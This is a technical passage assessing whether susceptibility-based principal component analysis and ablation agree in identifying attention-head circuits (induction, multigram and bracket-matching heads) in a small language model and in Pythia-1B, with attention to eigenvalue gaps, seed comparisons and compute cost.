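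Average susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, and from about ten tokens onwards they rise fastest for heads 1:0 to 1:5. Baker and colleagues point out that longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, which would fit if these heads suppress induction patterns, but they say the full explanation is unclear. The same rise would also occur if the loss on repeated tokens were more sensitive to changes in the weights.

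*Patterning*, by two of the same researchers, interprets PC2 more carefully, as the "balance" between the induction circuit and the rest of the model rather than the circuit alone. The data pattern is likewise the difference between word endings and induction patterns. This interpretation fits the evidence well. A change in either group of heads can change a token's score, and the separation is less clean without standardization, as expected if PC2 measures relative differences. The paper also claims that the other heads actively suppress the repeated token, but the susceptibilities would look much the same if those heads had no particular role in induction and their values on repeated tokens came mainly from the shared term.

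### PC3 and closing brackets

Baker and colleagues link PC3 partly to closing brackets and to heads 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5. The same three heads were labelled as bracket-matching in the ablation study, so the two methods seem to agree here too. But the right-delimiter category contains only actual closing brackets, whereas the ablation study's template was much wider, which mattered especially for the label of 1:3.

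PC3 is harder to interpret than PC2 because it stands out less from the components after it. In layer 0, PC3 explains 0.73% of the variance and the last five components explain 0.42% each on average, so PC4 must explain between 0.42% and 0.73%. In layer 1, PC4 must explain between 0.07% and 0.11%. If PC4 is near the top of its range, small errors in the susceptibilities could mix PC3 and PC4 and change the loadings of individual heads. Head 1:4, which had been classed by ablation as a multigram head with no special role in matching brackets, doesn't fully fit this account. Its loading would be easier to interpret if the researchers repeated the sampling to see whether the loading changed.

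## When the components are stable

Someone who repeats the analysis can change the tokens in the table, the random draws of the weights, the preparation of the table or the training seed of the model. A component may survive one of these changes and not another, so it helps to keep them apart. The evidence so far is uneven:

| What changes | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Ten redraws, first seed only | Loadings barely change |
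| Draws of the weights | No repeat with the same settings; one new run with smaller steps | PC2 explains 2.24% instead of 2.62% |
| Preparation of the table | Both layers together; checkpoints from the whole of training | The circuit no longer matches the signs of PC2 |
| Training seed | Four seeds | The researchers find the circuit in PC2 each time |

### Why the gap between eigenvalues matters

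The absolute value of the cosine between the PC2 loadings from two runs measures how similar the two components are. The cosine's sign is ignored because the sign of a component is arbitrary. A value near 1 means that PC2 is nearly the same direction in both runs.

How far an error can turn a component depends on how close its eigenvalue is to the others. Take two components with eigenvalues λ and μ, whose scores are uncorrelated by construction. Suppose that an error in the data leaves their variances alone but gives their scores a covariance c. Principal component analysis will then return directions that are turned by an angle θ, where

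tan 2θ = 2c / (λ − μ).

If the eigenvalues are far apart, a small c hardly matters. If they are equal, any c at all turns the components by 45°. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a general bound for an error matrix E of any kind. In one common version,

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / g,

where g is the distance from the component's eigenvalue to the nearest other one and ‖E‖ is the most that E can stretch a vector of length one. This is a worst case, and the actual turn is often much smaller.

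The published percentages can be converted into eigenvalues, because the total variance of a standardized table equals its number of columns. With eight columns, PC2 in layer 0 has an eigenvalue of 0.0183 × 8, or 0.146, and PC3 has 0.058, so the gap is 0.088. In layer 1 the two eigenvalues are 0.031 and 0.009, and the gap is only 0.022. For the table with all sixteen heads, Wang and colleagues report in *Embryology of a Language Model* that the first six components explain 95.19%, 2.62%, 0.58%, 0.33%, 0.28% and 0.22% of the variance. The last column below shows how far an error of c = 0.004 would turn each pair of components:

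| Heads in the table | Components | Gap | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | PC2 and PC3 | 0.088 | 2.6° |
| Layer 1 | PC2 and PC3 | 0.022 | 10° |
| Layer 1 | PC3 and PC4 | at most 0.003 | at least 34° |
| Both layers | PC2 and PC3 | 0.326 | 0.7° |
| Both layers | PC3 and PC4 | 0.040 | 6° |
| Both layers | PC4 and PC5 | 0.008 | 22° |
| Both layers | PC5 and PC6 | 0.010 | 20° |

The value of 0.004 is arbitrary, since nobody has measured the real errors, but the differences between the rows don't depend on it much. PC2 is very stable in the joint table, fairly stable in layer 0, and less stable in layer 1. The Davis–Kahan bound guarantees that PC2 turns by less than 30° in layer 1 only if ‖E‖ is below about 0.006. The correlations in that layer average about 0.99, so errors in the third decimal place could matter.

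The later components are much less stable. In the joint table, PC4, PC5 and PC6 can easily rotate into one another, and PC3 explains a similar amount of variance. Wang and colleagues didn't rely on a plot of the first three components for a similar reason. From PC3 onwards, the components explain comparable amounts of variance, so they saw no obvious reason to prefer PC3 to the next few. They also observe that numbers stand out only in PC5. In another run, the same structure might appear in PC4 or be spread over both. It would be safer to check whether numbers stand out anywhere in the space spanned by PC3 to PC6, although that space is stable only if there is a clear gap in explained variance after PC6.

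### New tokens and new draws of the weights

Baker and colleagues conclude from their ten redraws of 20,000 tokens per collection that the components are stable enough to justify their interpretations. With so many rows, though, the test was very unlikely to fail. If the rows are independent and normally distributed, sampling n of them typically mixes PC2 and PC3 by an angle of about

√(λ₂λ₃ / n) / (λ₂ − λ₃)

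radians. For 260,000 rows this is about 0.1° in either layer.

The rows are not independent, because many come from the same texts. Baker and colleagues measured susceptibilities on 160 contexts from each collection, or about 164,000 tokens per collection. The ten draws presumably came from this pool, so they used the same 160 contexts each time and shared about an eighth of their tokens. Even if each of the 2,080 contexts in the 13 collections counted as one independent row, the formula would give about 1°. The choice of texts is therefore unlikely to be a serious problem for PC2, as long as the mix of collections stays the same. The redraws keep that mix fixed, so they can't show whether PC2 depends heavily on one collection, such as computer code.

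Errors from the sampler could be more serious. If such an error added noise to the column of a single head in layer 1, and the noise made up about 4% of the column's variance, it would create a component as large as PC2, with that head on one side and the other seven on the opposite side. In layer 0, the noise would have to make up about 17%. Baker and colleagues report no repeated run of the sampler with the same settings, so it is unknown whether the errors are anywhere near this size.

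There is some indirect evidence. For *Patterning*, the researchers measured the first seed again with steps of 0.0003 instead of 0.001 and 300 draws per chain instead of 100. They describe this as sampling the same process at a higher time resolution. The components of the sixteen-head table explain similar shares:

| | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 | PC4 | PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 95.19% | 2.62% | 0.58% | 0.33% | 0.28% |
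| Smaller steps, more draws | 95.75% | 2.24% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.24% |

PC2 again explains several times as much variance as PC3. Its share is about 15% lower than before, which is more than one would expect from a new choice of tokens. *Patterning* doesn't state whether the second set of figures comes from standardized columns, so the difference could come from either the sampler or the preparation of the table. Similar shares also don't prove that the loadings are similar, because two runs could each have a PC2 that explains 2.5% of the variance but separates quite different heads.

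The published susceptibilities are averages over four chains, each with its own random noise. A better check would be to run the analysis on each chain separately and compare the loadings, which would need no new sampling. Each chain's table would be noisier than the averaged one, so poor agreement would be hard to interpret, but good agreement would be strong evidence that PC2 doesn't depend on a few unusual draws.

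### Four seeds with different heads

One can't compare seeds by head number, because swapping all the weights of two heads in a layer would leave the model's function unchanged. In their ablation study, Wang and colleagues identified these roles:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
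| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Seeds 2 and 3 each have only one previous-token head and one induction head. The remaining heads in every seed seem to be multigram heads.

Baker and colleagues compared the seeds by role. They ran the analysis on each seed, with a separate table for each layer, and checked whether the heads with positive loadings on PC2 were the ones in that seed's induction circuit. They report that this holds in all four seeds. Head 1:6, for example, should be on the positive side in seeds 1 and 3 and on the negative side in seeds 2 and 4, where it is a multigram head. Unlike the repeated ablation searches described earlier, which used one trained model at a time, this comparison tests whether a result carries over to a separately trained model.

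The researchers show the loadings for each seed but give no single number for the agreement. Baker and colleagues describe the circuit as the heads with positive loadings, while Wang and colleagues, summarizing the same result, write of a "strong positive loading" on these heads. The second wording would allow a head outside the circuit to have a weak positive loading. The signs would then not match the circuit exactly, but the general result would still hold.

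#### Could the matches be luck?

Eight heads can have 256 patterns of signs. Two of these match any given split, so random signs would match 1 time in 128, or 0.8% of the time. A uniform PC1 rules out two of the other patterns, which raises the chance to 1 in 127.

These figures assume that the researcher chose PC2 before looking at the results. If a match on any of the seven components after PC1 would have counted, the chance of at least one match rises to about 5%, treating the components as independent. If a split with one misplaced head would also have counted, each component has nine acceptable splits instead of one, and the chance rises to about 40%. A researcher who chooses the component and the standard of success after looking will therefore often find a "circuit" in random signs.

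The other seeds largely remove this worry. Even if PC2 was chosen by looking at the first seed, that choice leaves no such freedom in seeds 2, 3 and 4. These seeds have six splits to match, two in each. Someone who knew how many heads belonged on each side but otherwise guessed would get all six right about once in 79 million attempts. Luck could explain the result only if the researchers had badly misread the loadings.

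A systematic cause other than the circuit is harder to rule out. All four models have the same architecture and training data, and their susceptibilities come from the same estimator and settings. If that estimator gives unusual values for any head with a sharply focused attention pattern, it will do so in every seed.

Induction heads are also distinctive in other measurements. Wang and colleagues tracked each head's local learning coefficient over training, sorted the first seed's curves into two groups per layer by shape, and applied these groups to the other seeds. In layer 1, this picked out exactly the induction heads in all three seeds. In layer 0, it picked out the previous-token and current-token heads in seeds 2 and 4, but in seed 3 it also included three multigram heads. A much simpler description is therefore enough to find the induction heads, and PC2 may partly reflect whatever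 distinguishes them in these curves.

The layer 0 labels are also somewhat uncertain. When Wang and colleagues used three groups, head 0:4 in seed 2 was grouped with the current-token head. They describe 0:4 as a previous-token head in the wrong group, but they list only 0:1 as a previous-token head for that seed. If 0:4 belongs to the circuit, a component that separates 0:1 and 0:6 from the other six heads doesn't match the circuit exactly.

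#### Comparing seeds without labels

One could avoid the labels by comparing tokens, since a token in its context is the same for every model seed. Baker and colleagues chose their contexts with a fixed random seed, so the tables for the four models can cover the same texts. Correlating two models' PC2 scores across these tokens would show whether the same text drives PC2 in both. If the correlation were high, one could then check which heads have large loadings in each model. This would work even for a circuit that nobody had identified.

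The published comparisons are coarser. Wang and colleagues averaged the susceptibilities over each kind of token and followed the averages through training. The curves had similar shapes in all four seeds, with the largest differences late in training, when the heads had begun to diverge. The two-dimensional maps of the tokens also looked alike across seeds, with induction patterns on one side and word endings on the other. However, in seeds 1 and 2 but not 3 and 4, tokens in long runs of spaces separated from the rest of the map partway through training, and the researchers didn't investigate why.

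### One table or two

When all sixteen heads are in one table, PC2 no longer separates the circuit by sign. Wang and colleagues report that its loadings are broadly positive in layer 0 and negative in layer 1. The circuit is still visible within each layer. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest positive loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads are the least negative in layer 1. These invented loadings have the same form:

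| Heads | Loading on PC2 | Loading minus the layer's average |
|---|---|---|
| Three circuit heads in layer 0 | 0.36 | 0.125 |
| Five other heads in layer 0 | 0.16 | −0.075 |
| Two induction heads in layer 1 | −0.10 | 0.135 |
| Six multigram heads in layer 1 | −0.28 | −0.045 |

Someone who knew nothing about the model and grouped the heads by the sign of their loadings would find the two layers. They would find the circuit if they first subtracted each layer's average loading, which is a reasonable step but easier to think of when one already knows the answer.

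Two papers explain the pattern differently. Wang and colleagues present it as the result of putting both layers in one table. *Patterning* links it to standardization. According to that paper, PC2 has positive loadings in layer 0 and negative ones in layer 1 in the raw table, and the circuit separates more cleanly after each column has been standardized. But the clean result that it refers to comes from Baker and colleagues, who standardized the columns and also analysed the layers separately. The comparison therefore changes two things at once:

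| | Standardized columns | Raw columns |
|---|---|---|
| A table for each layer | Signs separate the circuit | No published result |
| One table for both layers | Signs separate the layers | Signs separate the layers, less cleanly for the circuit |

Wang and colleagues' sixteen-head table had standardized columns and still shows the split between layers, so a lack of standardization can't be the cause.

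The published eigenvalues also support the explanation based on joining the layers. In the separate tables, PC1 has an eigenvalue of 7.63 in layer 0 and 7.93 in layer 1. These two components are close to plain averages over the heads of each layer, and together they account for 15.56 of the total variance of 16 in the joint table. PC1 of the joint table has an eigenvalue of 15.23, so it can account for at most that much of the 15.56, which leaves at least 0.33 for the difference between the two layers. That is more than twice the eigenvalue of PC2 in layer 0 (0.15) and about ten times that in layer 1 (0.03). If the tables in the two papers are otherwise equivalent, the difference between layers should therefore dominate PC2 in the joint table, whose eigenvalue is 0.42.

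Standardization can still affect how clearly the circuit appears. The effect on PC2 can be large because PC2 consists of what remains after removing the response that all heads share. If two heads are equally correlated with that shared response but one head's column has twice the standard deviation, that column has four times the remaining variance. In the test model, the susceptibilities on space tokens in computer code have a standard deviation of 0.52 for head 0:0 and 0.73 for head 0:1, so the second has nearly twice the variance.

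PC2 in the joint table is still related to induction. Wang and colleagues found that, for induction patterns alone, the share of variance along PC2 rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500, as the induction heads formed. The loadings also had the same form in all four seeds. Two different versions of PC2 are therefore stable across seeds, one that separates the circuit by sign and one that separates the layers. Agreement between seeds shows that a result is reproducible, but the result can still depend on how the researcher set up the table.

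### Components over the course of training

Baker and colleagues also ran an analysis in which each row is a whole collection of text at one point in training. They measured the dataset-level susceptibilities of all sixteen heads at 29 checkpoints, stacked the results for all the collections in one table, and standardized the columns. Three components explain about 98% of the variance:

| Component | Share | Strong positive loadings | Strong negative loadings |
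|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 85.78% | All heads | None |
| PC2 | 10.76% | 0:1 | 1:0 to 1:5 |
| PC3 | 1.63% | 0:0, 0:5 | 0:2, 0:7, 1:6, 1:7 |

The researchers consider this a non-trivial check on their main result, and for layer 1 it is. The analysis separates the six multigram heads, which stand out in PC2, from the two induction heads, which stand out in PC3. It also uses a separate run of the sampler, with more draws and larger batches, so the distinction in layer 1 is less likely to come from a few unlucky draws.

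However, the analysis doesn't recover the induction circuit as a group. Heads 0:1 and 0:4 are both previous-token heads, but only 0:1 loads strongly on PC2. In PC3, the current-token head 0:5 has the opposite sign to the induction heads and the same sign as 0:0, a multigram head. A researcher with only this table would probably have proposed different groups.

Changes over time also create a problem that the table of tokens doesn't have. Principal component analysis can find smooth, regular patterns in a time series that has no structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a random walk, in which every step is independent of the ones before. If the walk has many more dimensions than steps, its score on the k-th component after t of n steps is proportional to

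cos(πkt / n),

and that component explains a share of 6/(π²k²) of the variance. PC1 is therefore half a wave and explains 61%, PC2 is a full wave and explains 15%, and PC3 explains 7%. Plotting one score against another gives a neat curve with turning points, although the walk never changed its behaviour. If the walk also drifts steadily in one direction, PC1 picks out the drift and the remaining components behave as before. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein analysed the weights of two image classifiers during training, the variance was spread over the components much as in a random walk with drift.

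These percentages don't carry over directly to the attention heads, because the table has only sixteen columns and each collection contributes 29 checkpoints. PC2 and PC3 explain 76% and 11% of the variance left after PC1, compared with 61% and 15% for the first two components of a random walk. The theory matters more as a warning about how to read the scores. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, point out that in general such methods optimize a statistical property of the data, which may not correspond to the most intuitive explanation. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), which Baker and colleagues cite for their method, gives a similar warning about turning points. It treats the trend in its own plots as meaningful only because a separate measurement, the loss on unfamiliar data, shows the same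 trend.

A random walk doesn't favour particular heads, so this artefact can't by itself explain why all six multigram heads stand out in PC2, but the timing of their development might. Suppose two heads develop early, with values of 0, 1 and 1 at the start, middle and end of training, and two develop late, with values of 0, 0 and 1. After standardization, PC1 is uniform and explains 75% of the variance, while PC2 explains 25% and contrasts the early heads with the late ones. All four heads have the same value at the end, so PC2 separates them only by when they changed.

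Something similar could happen in the test model, where the common token sequences, the previous-token heads and the induction heads appeared in successive stages. The early stages get extra weight because 11 of the 29 checkpoints are from the first 1,000 steps, which are 2% of training. Heads that develop at the same time may well have related functions, so grouping them by timing is still informative, but it isn't a second measurement of which heads respond alike in the finished model.

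One way to tell the two apart would be to analyse the changes between consecutive checkpoints instead of the values themselves. In a random walk these changes are independent, so the artificial waves disappear. Another way would be to simulate random walks with the same number of heads, collections and checkpoints, and count how often their components separate the known types of heads as well as the components from the real data do.

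## Where the two approaches agree and disagree

In the test model, structural inference and ablation identify roughly the same groups of heads, but their measurements on individual tokens are almost unrelated. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods change the model in different ways and use different kinds of evidence.

### What each method measures

| | Structural inference | Ablation and patching |
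|---|---|---|
| Change to the model | Many small random changes to one head's weights | One removal or replacement of a head's output |
| Evidence that heads belong together | Their responses rise and fall together across tokens | The behaviour suffers without them |
| Result | Groups of heads, and the kinds of text they respond to | Heads and, with path patching, the connections between them |
| Needed in advance | A collection of texts and settings for the sampler | A behaviour, a replacement and a measure of performance |

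The last row of the table exaggerates the difference. Ablation can be used without a task by recording the loss on every token and looking for patterns afterwards. Wang and colleagues labelled the multigram heads this way.

A head's weights affect the rest of the model only through the head's output. Ji and colleagues point out that recording the output of a head with altered weights and patching it into the original model therefore gives the same predictions as the altered model. So a weight change is a kind of patching that replaces the head's output with that of a slightly different head. Zero ablation has the same effect as setting the head's output matrix to zero, so it is also a weight change. But zero ablation takes one large step in one direction, while the sampler averages over steps in all directions.

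The direction of the step can matter a great deal. Take the earlier model with one weight w, where the overall loss rises as w²/2, and let the loss on a token change by a·w²/2 + b·w. Suppose that removing the head means moving from w = 0 to w = −1:

| Token | a | b | Susceptibility, times 2(nβ)² | Change in loss after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
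| B | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Tokens A and B have the same susceptibility, but ablation makes A harder to predict and B easier. The slope b cancels when w moves both ways, but not when w moves only one way.

The data can also constrain a component's weights without the model depending heavily on that component. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a model's output is a single weight multiplied by a nonzero constant s. The data fix the weight, so the learning coefficient is 1/2 for every s. Changing the weight from 1 to 0 has an effect of s²/2, which can be as small or as large as s makes it.

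Both approaches can miss redundancy when they examine heads one at a time. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with an output a + b − ab, where a and b are both 1 in the trained model. Setting either to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 changes it to 0. Small changes to a alone also have no effect, because the output is always 1 when b is 1. A susceptibility for a alone would therefore miss the redundancy, as single ablation does.

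Structural inference may have an advantage when a computation is spread over many heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* describes a "spacing fin", a group of tokens in long runs of spaces. Tokens nearer the fin's edge follow longer runs, up to 665 spacing tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, but they have no mechanistic explanation yet and propose analyzing the fin in more detail. No small set of heads obviously does the counting, so it isn't clear which heads a researcher would ablate first.

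### Cost

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of analysing one checkpoint as

mC(T + kF),

where m is the number of components, C the number of sampled weight settings (around 100), T the time for one training step, k the number of probe datasets, and F the time for a forward pass on one of them. For each component, every sample takes roughly one training step to generate and then a forward pass on each dataset.

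The paper compares the compute needed for susceptibilities with that for circuit discovery by ablation, which also needs forward passes for each component. Both grow linearly with the number of heads, m, but susceptibilities need much more compute because of the factor C. Ablating each head once takes only mkF, and susceptibilities take C(1 + T/kF) times as much.

For the per-token values in the test model, C is 400 (four chains of 100 draws each). Each sampling step used 16 contexts, so T corresponds to 48 contexts if a training step takes three times as long as a forward pass. The 13 collections had 160 contexts each, so kF corresponds to 2,080. The ratio is then about 409. If sampling took 200 GPU-hours per seed, zero-ablating all sixteen heads on the same texts should take about half an hour on one GPU.

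With the computation used for the susceptibilities, one could instead ablate about 6,500 different groups of heads, enough to cover every group of up to four heads and most groups of five. In a model this small, there is little reason to use structural inference to save computation.

In models with more heads, structural inference could find groups of three or more heads with less compute than ablation, provided that it finds the right ones. Baker and colleagues ran susceptibilities on all 384 heads in each of two larger Pythia models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, for about $2,000 and $5,000 per checkpoint. With C at 400, susceptibilities for 384 heads would take about as much compute as 154,000 ablations. That is enough to ablate all 73,536 pairs of heads, but not all 9.4 million groups of three. Attribution patching takes much less compute than either method, but it requires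 a task and can be inaccurate.

### Agreement on groups of heads

| Group | Main basis of the label | Match in the components |
|---|---|---|
| Induction circuit | Attention patterns | PC2 in each layer, in all four seeds |
| Multigram heads | Ablation, after setting the other types aside | The other side of PC2 |
| Bracket-matching heads | Ablation | PC3, in part |

The match is best for the induction circuit, but those heads were labeled mainly by their attention patterns, so it mostly shows that susceptibilities agree with attention patterns. The match is much less clear for the bracket-matching heads, whose labels depend mainly on ablation.

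The multigram heads add little to the evidence from PC2, because they are the heads left over after PC2 separates out the induction circuit. Only the analysis over training checkpoints gives them some independent support.

Five heads across the two layers have positive loadings on PC3, including all three bracket-matching heads. A random choice of five heads out of sixteen would include all three about once in 56 attempts. That is suggestive, but the odds would be less impressive if a match on a later component would also have counted. The group also includes head 1:4, which ablation had linked to verb-particle phrases and to web addresses, where "://" comes before a later "/". Baker and colleagues suggest that these could be viewed as generalized brackets. They may be right, but with a definition that broad, many other heads might also count as bracket-matching.

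### How independent is the agreement?

Researchers use the labels only after computing the components, to decide what each component means. Earlier work had linked two of the six patterns in the main analysis, induction and closing brackets, to particular heads in this model. The researchers also already knew which heads should go together when they judged how well the loadings matched.

The other three seeds make it unlikely that the match is a coincidence, but they don't show that someone without the labels would have found the circuit. That person would have had to choose separate tables for the two layers, treat PC2 as important despite its tiny share of the variance, and join the results from the two layers. Each choice is defensible, but it is easier to make for someone who already knows the answer. The results so far show that structural inference can recover a known circuit, which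 is easier than discovering an unknown one.

A blind test would be fairly simple. One researcher would receive a new model's susceptibilities without labels, propose groups of heads, and predict on which tokens each group matters. Another would ablate those groups and several random groups of the same size, without knowing which were which. The spacing fin would be a good case to include because it had no earlier label.

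The study that assigned the labels provides a partial precedent. At the end of training, induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 had nearly identical local learning coefficients on general text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher one on computer code. Wang and colleagues therefore predicted that 1:6 had specialized in repeated patterns common in code, and ablation examples later supported this. The precedent is partial because they measured a learning coefficient rather than a susceptibility, though both come from random weight changes.

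### Disagreement on individual tokens

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibilities with zero ablation for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on computer code and on mathematics problems. For each token, they measured how much ablating the head changed the loss, and correlated that change with the head's susceptibility. The correlation was negligible in all four cases. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities provide information that ablation doesn't, though the correlation would also be negligible if the susceptibilities were pure noise.

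The response that all heads share could also explain the weak agreement. PC1 leaves only a fraction s of the variance for differences between heads, 4.66% in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1. If the ablation effect matched the head-specific part of a column perfectly and was unrelated to the shared part, its correlation with the whole column would be √s, which is 0.22 for a typical head in layer 0 and 0.09 in layer 1. The two methods could therefore agree perfectly on what is specific to head 1:2 and still show almost no correlation.

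This comparison therefore can't distinguish new information from noise. A more informative test would subtract the shared component first, then correlate the remainder of each head's column with the ablation effects of every head. If the measurements agree, the remainder for head 1:2 should match the effects of ablating 1:2 better than those of ablating, say, 1:3. Rank correlations would be safer because ablation changes the loss a lot on a few tokens and very little on most.

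Baker and colleagues also give an example from a legal text, coloured by three measurements for head 1:4. Induction patterns stand out through their positive susceptibilities but are not visible in the ablation effects or the original loss. Their absence from the ablation effects is a problem for the claim that 1:4 suppresses repeated tokens, because removing a head that lowers a token's probability should make that token easier to predict.

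Several multigram heads may suppress the same tokens, so that removing one makes little difference. Ablating heads 1:0 to 1:5 together would test this. If they do suppress repeated tokens, the loss on those tokens should fall, or at least rise much less than on others. Baker and colleagues cite a head in GPT-2 small that does inhibit copying. A simpler explanation for the positive values in the legal text is that they belong to the shared response, since the average raw susceptibility to induction patterns is positive for every head, including the induction heads.

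The researchers also found no simple relation when they compared their results with direct effects on output scores, but this comparison is even less informative than it first seems. They averaged each head's effect on a token over the head's internal channels, of which there are 32 in the test model, and the sign of each channel is arbitrary. Suppose a head has two channels that affect the score of "cat" with weights of 0.6 and 0.2, an average of 0.4. Flipping the sign of both the first channel's input and its output weight changes the average to −0.2, but the head still computes exactly the same thing. The average therefore can't show whether the head promotes "cat". The researchers could instead calculate how much the head's actual output at each position adds to the score of the token that comes next.

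Pure noise is the least likely explanation, because noise would not separate the induction circuit in four models. The two methods measure different things, as the example with tokens A and B shows, so their results could differ even if both measurements were perfect. It is not yet known whether susceptibilities contain useful information that ablation misses. To show that they do, researchers would need to derive a prediction from the susceptibilities that does not follow from single ablations, then confirm it with an independent test.

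### Running the same analysis on ablation effects

These comparisons take one head at a time, but the main result of structural inference is about groups of heads. A more direct test would use a second table with the same tokens and the same sixteen heads, where each entry is the change in loss on that token after ablating that head. One could standardize this table, run the same principal component analysis, and check whether it finds the same groups.

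There is a good reason to expect that it might. If an induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, removing either should hurt the same tokens. Here are some invented changes in loss:

| Token | Previous-token head removed | Induction head removed | Multigram head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated surname | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| Repeated chemical name | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| End of a common phrase | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
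| End of another common phrase | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The first two columns correlate almost perfectly with each other, and both have a correlation of about −0.95 with the third. Principal component analysis would group the previous-token head with the induction head even though they are in different layers. Baker and colleagues had to do this by hand.

The analysis would work less well for heads that compensate for each other, because their columns may contain mostly small, unrelated effects. The few tokens with very large changes could also dominate the components, so repeating the analysis on the ranks of the changes would be sensible.

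If ablation effects gave the same groups, researchers could find the induction circuit with about 1/400 of the compute, and direct interventions would support the grouping. If ablation effects gave no clear groups, that would be much better evidence that susceptibilities add information beyond ablation than the token-level correlations are.

### A comparison in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues carried out the most detailed comparison of the two kinds of measurement, in Pythia-1B. They asked whether a component's effect under ablation correlates with how sensitive the model's predictions are to changes in that component's weights, but they didn't compute susceptibilities or run a principal component analysis. They measured all 144 components (eight heads and one MLP in each of 16 layers) at 154 points in training.

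#### The bracket circuit

The task was to close nested brackets of up to four types. After training, the model's top prediction was the correct closing bracket in 59.5% of cases. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are often legal too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the correct one first in 86% of cases.

The researchers identified the circuit with interventions and standard interpretability tools before comparing it with the weights. They zero-ablated each component, then restored components to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of the normal preference for the correct bracket. They also used attention patterns, path patching and other tests to help assign roles to 26 components. Early components encode the token and track which brackets are open, and later ones read off the required bracket type and turn it into a prediction.

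To check this account, the researchers removed the part of the relevant outputs that encodes the open brackets. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most of the labels in the small test model, because the experiment tests what information the components pass on as well as whether they matter.

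#### A correlation that is mostly shared

For the weights, the researchers changed one component at a time by random amounts of size r, relative to the typical size of its weights. They measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For small r, the average divergence is

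A r² + B r⁴.

A is half the trace of the component's Fisher information matrix, and Ji and colleagues call it the Fisher trace. A is large when small weight changes greatly affect the predictions. B describes how this effect departs from a quadratic curve as the weight changes grow.

For each component, they then calculated the rank correlation between changes in A and changes in the ablation effect from one checkpoint to the next, adjusting for overall loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation. The correlation was only slightly higher for the 26 circuit components (0.56) than for the other 118 (0.49).

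A control comparison changes how one should read this result. The researchers replaced each component's own ablation effect with the median effect across all components:

| Measurement of the component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | Correlation with the median ablation effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Estimated number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

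A component's Fisher trace correlates almost as well with the typical component's ablation effect as with its own, so most of the correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. The trace still contains some information about individual components, because for 82% of them it correlated more strongly with their own ablation effect than it typically did with another component's.

The correlation of 0.97 in the last row is much higher, but it mainly shows that weak and full ablation agree, because scaling an output slightly is already a weak form of ablation. Once the researchers controlled for sensitivity to this scaling, the correlation for the Fisher trace fell to 0.07. The estimated number of constrained directions is more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, but its correlation for the circuit components was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components become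 more important by having larger effects along directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't change the count.

#### Different inputs and different scales

At the end of training, the researchers also ranked the 144 components by an estimated learning coefficient and by zero ablation. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 on artificial bracket strings and 0.16 on brackets in natural text. For heads alone, the correlation on natural text was −0.18. The natural sample had 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for natural text.

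The result also depends on how one scales the random changes. The correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the changes had the same absolute size for every weight, instead of a size relative to the typical weight. Baker and colleagues sampled this way, so the lower figures may understate the correlation for their method. However, the result varies too much with the choice of scale to show whether the two approaches agree.

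The size of the intervention mattered much less. Ji and colleagues moved each output between 1% and 100% of the way to zero, and the correlation on artificial strings stayed near 0.64. On natural text the correlation was low even for the weakest interventions, so the drastic nature of ablation alone can't explain the disagreement there. They attribute it to the difference between moving an output in one direction and averaging over all directions in the weights.

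#### Heads that matter together

The eight heads in the first layer were an extreme case of redundancy. At step 32,000, removing all eight reduced the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, while the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint effect was 1.56 and the single effects added up to 1.33, so the heads had become much less redundant. The sum of their Fisher traces followed the sum of the single effects (the correlation between changes was 0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03). Fisher traces measured sensitivity to weight changes one head at a time, so they did not solve the problem of redundancy either.

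To study interactions, the researchers slightly scaled the outputs of two components, separately and together, and measured the part of the joint response that no combination of the separate responses could produce. They compared this with how much the effect of ablating both components differs from the sum of the effects of ablating each. Before comparing, they removed from that difference the interaction expected if the two components simply added to the output scores.

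The comparison covered 43 pairs of heads, 28 of them within the first layer. The median correlation over training was 0.16, 0.14 and 0.16 on three new batches of text, compared with about 0.05 for control pairs outside the chosen set. The relationship is weak, but it recurred on every batch, and it concerns interactions that ablating one head at a time can't detect.

#### What this implies for susceptibilities

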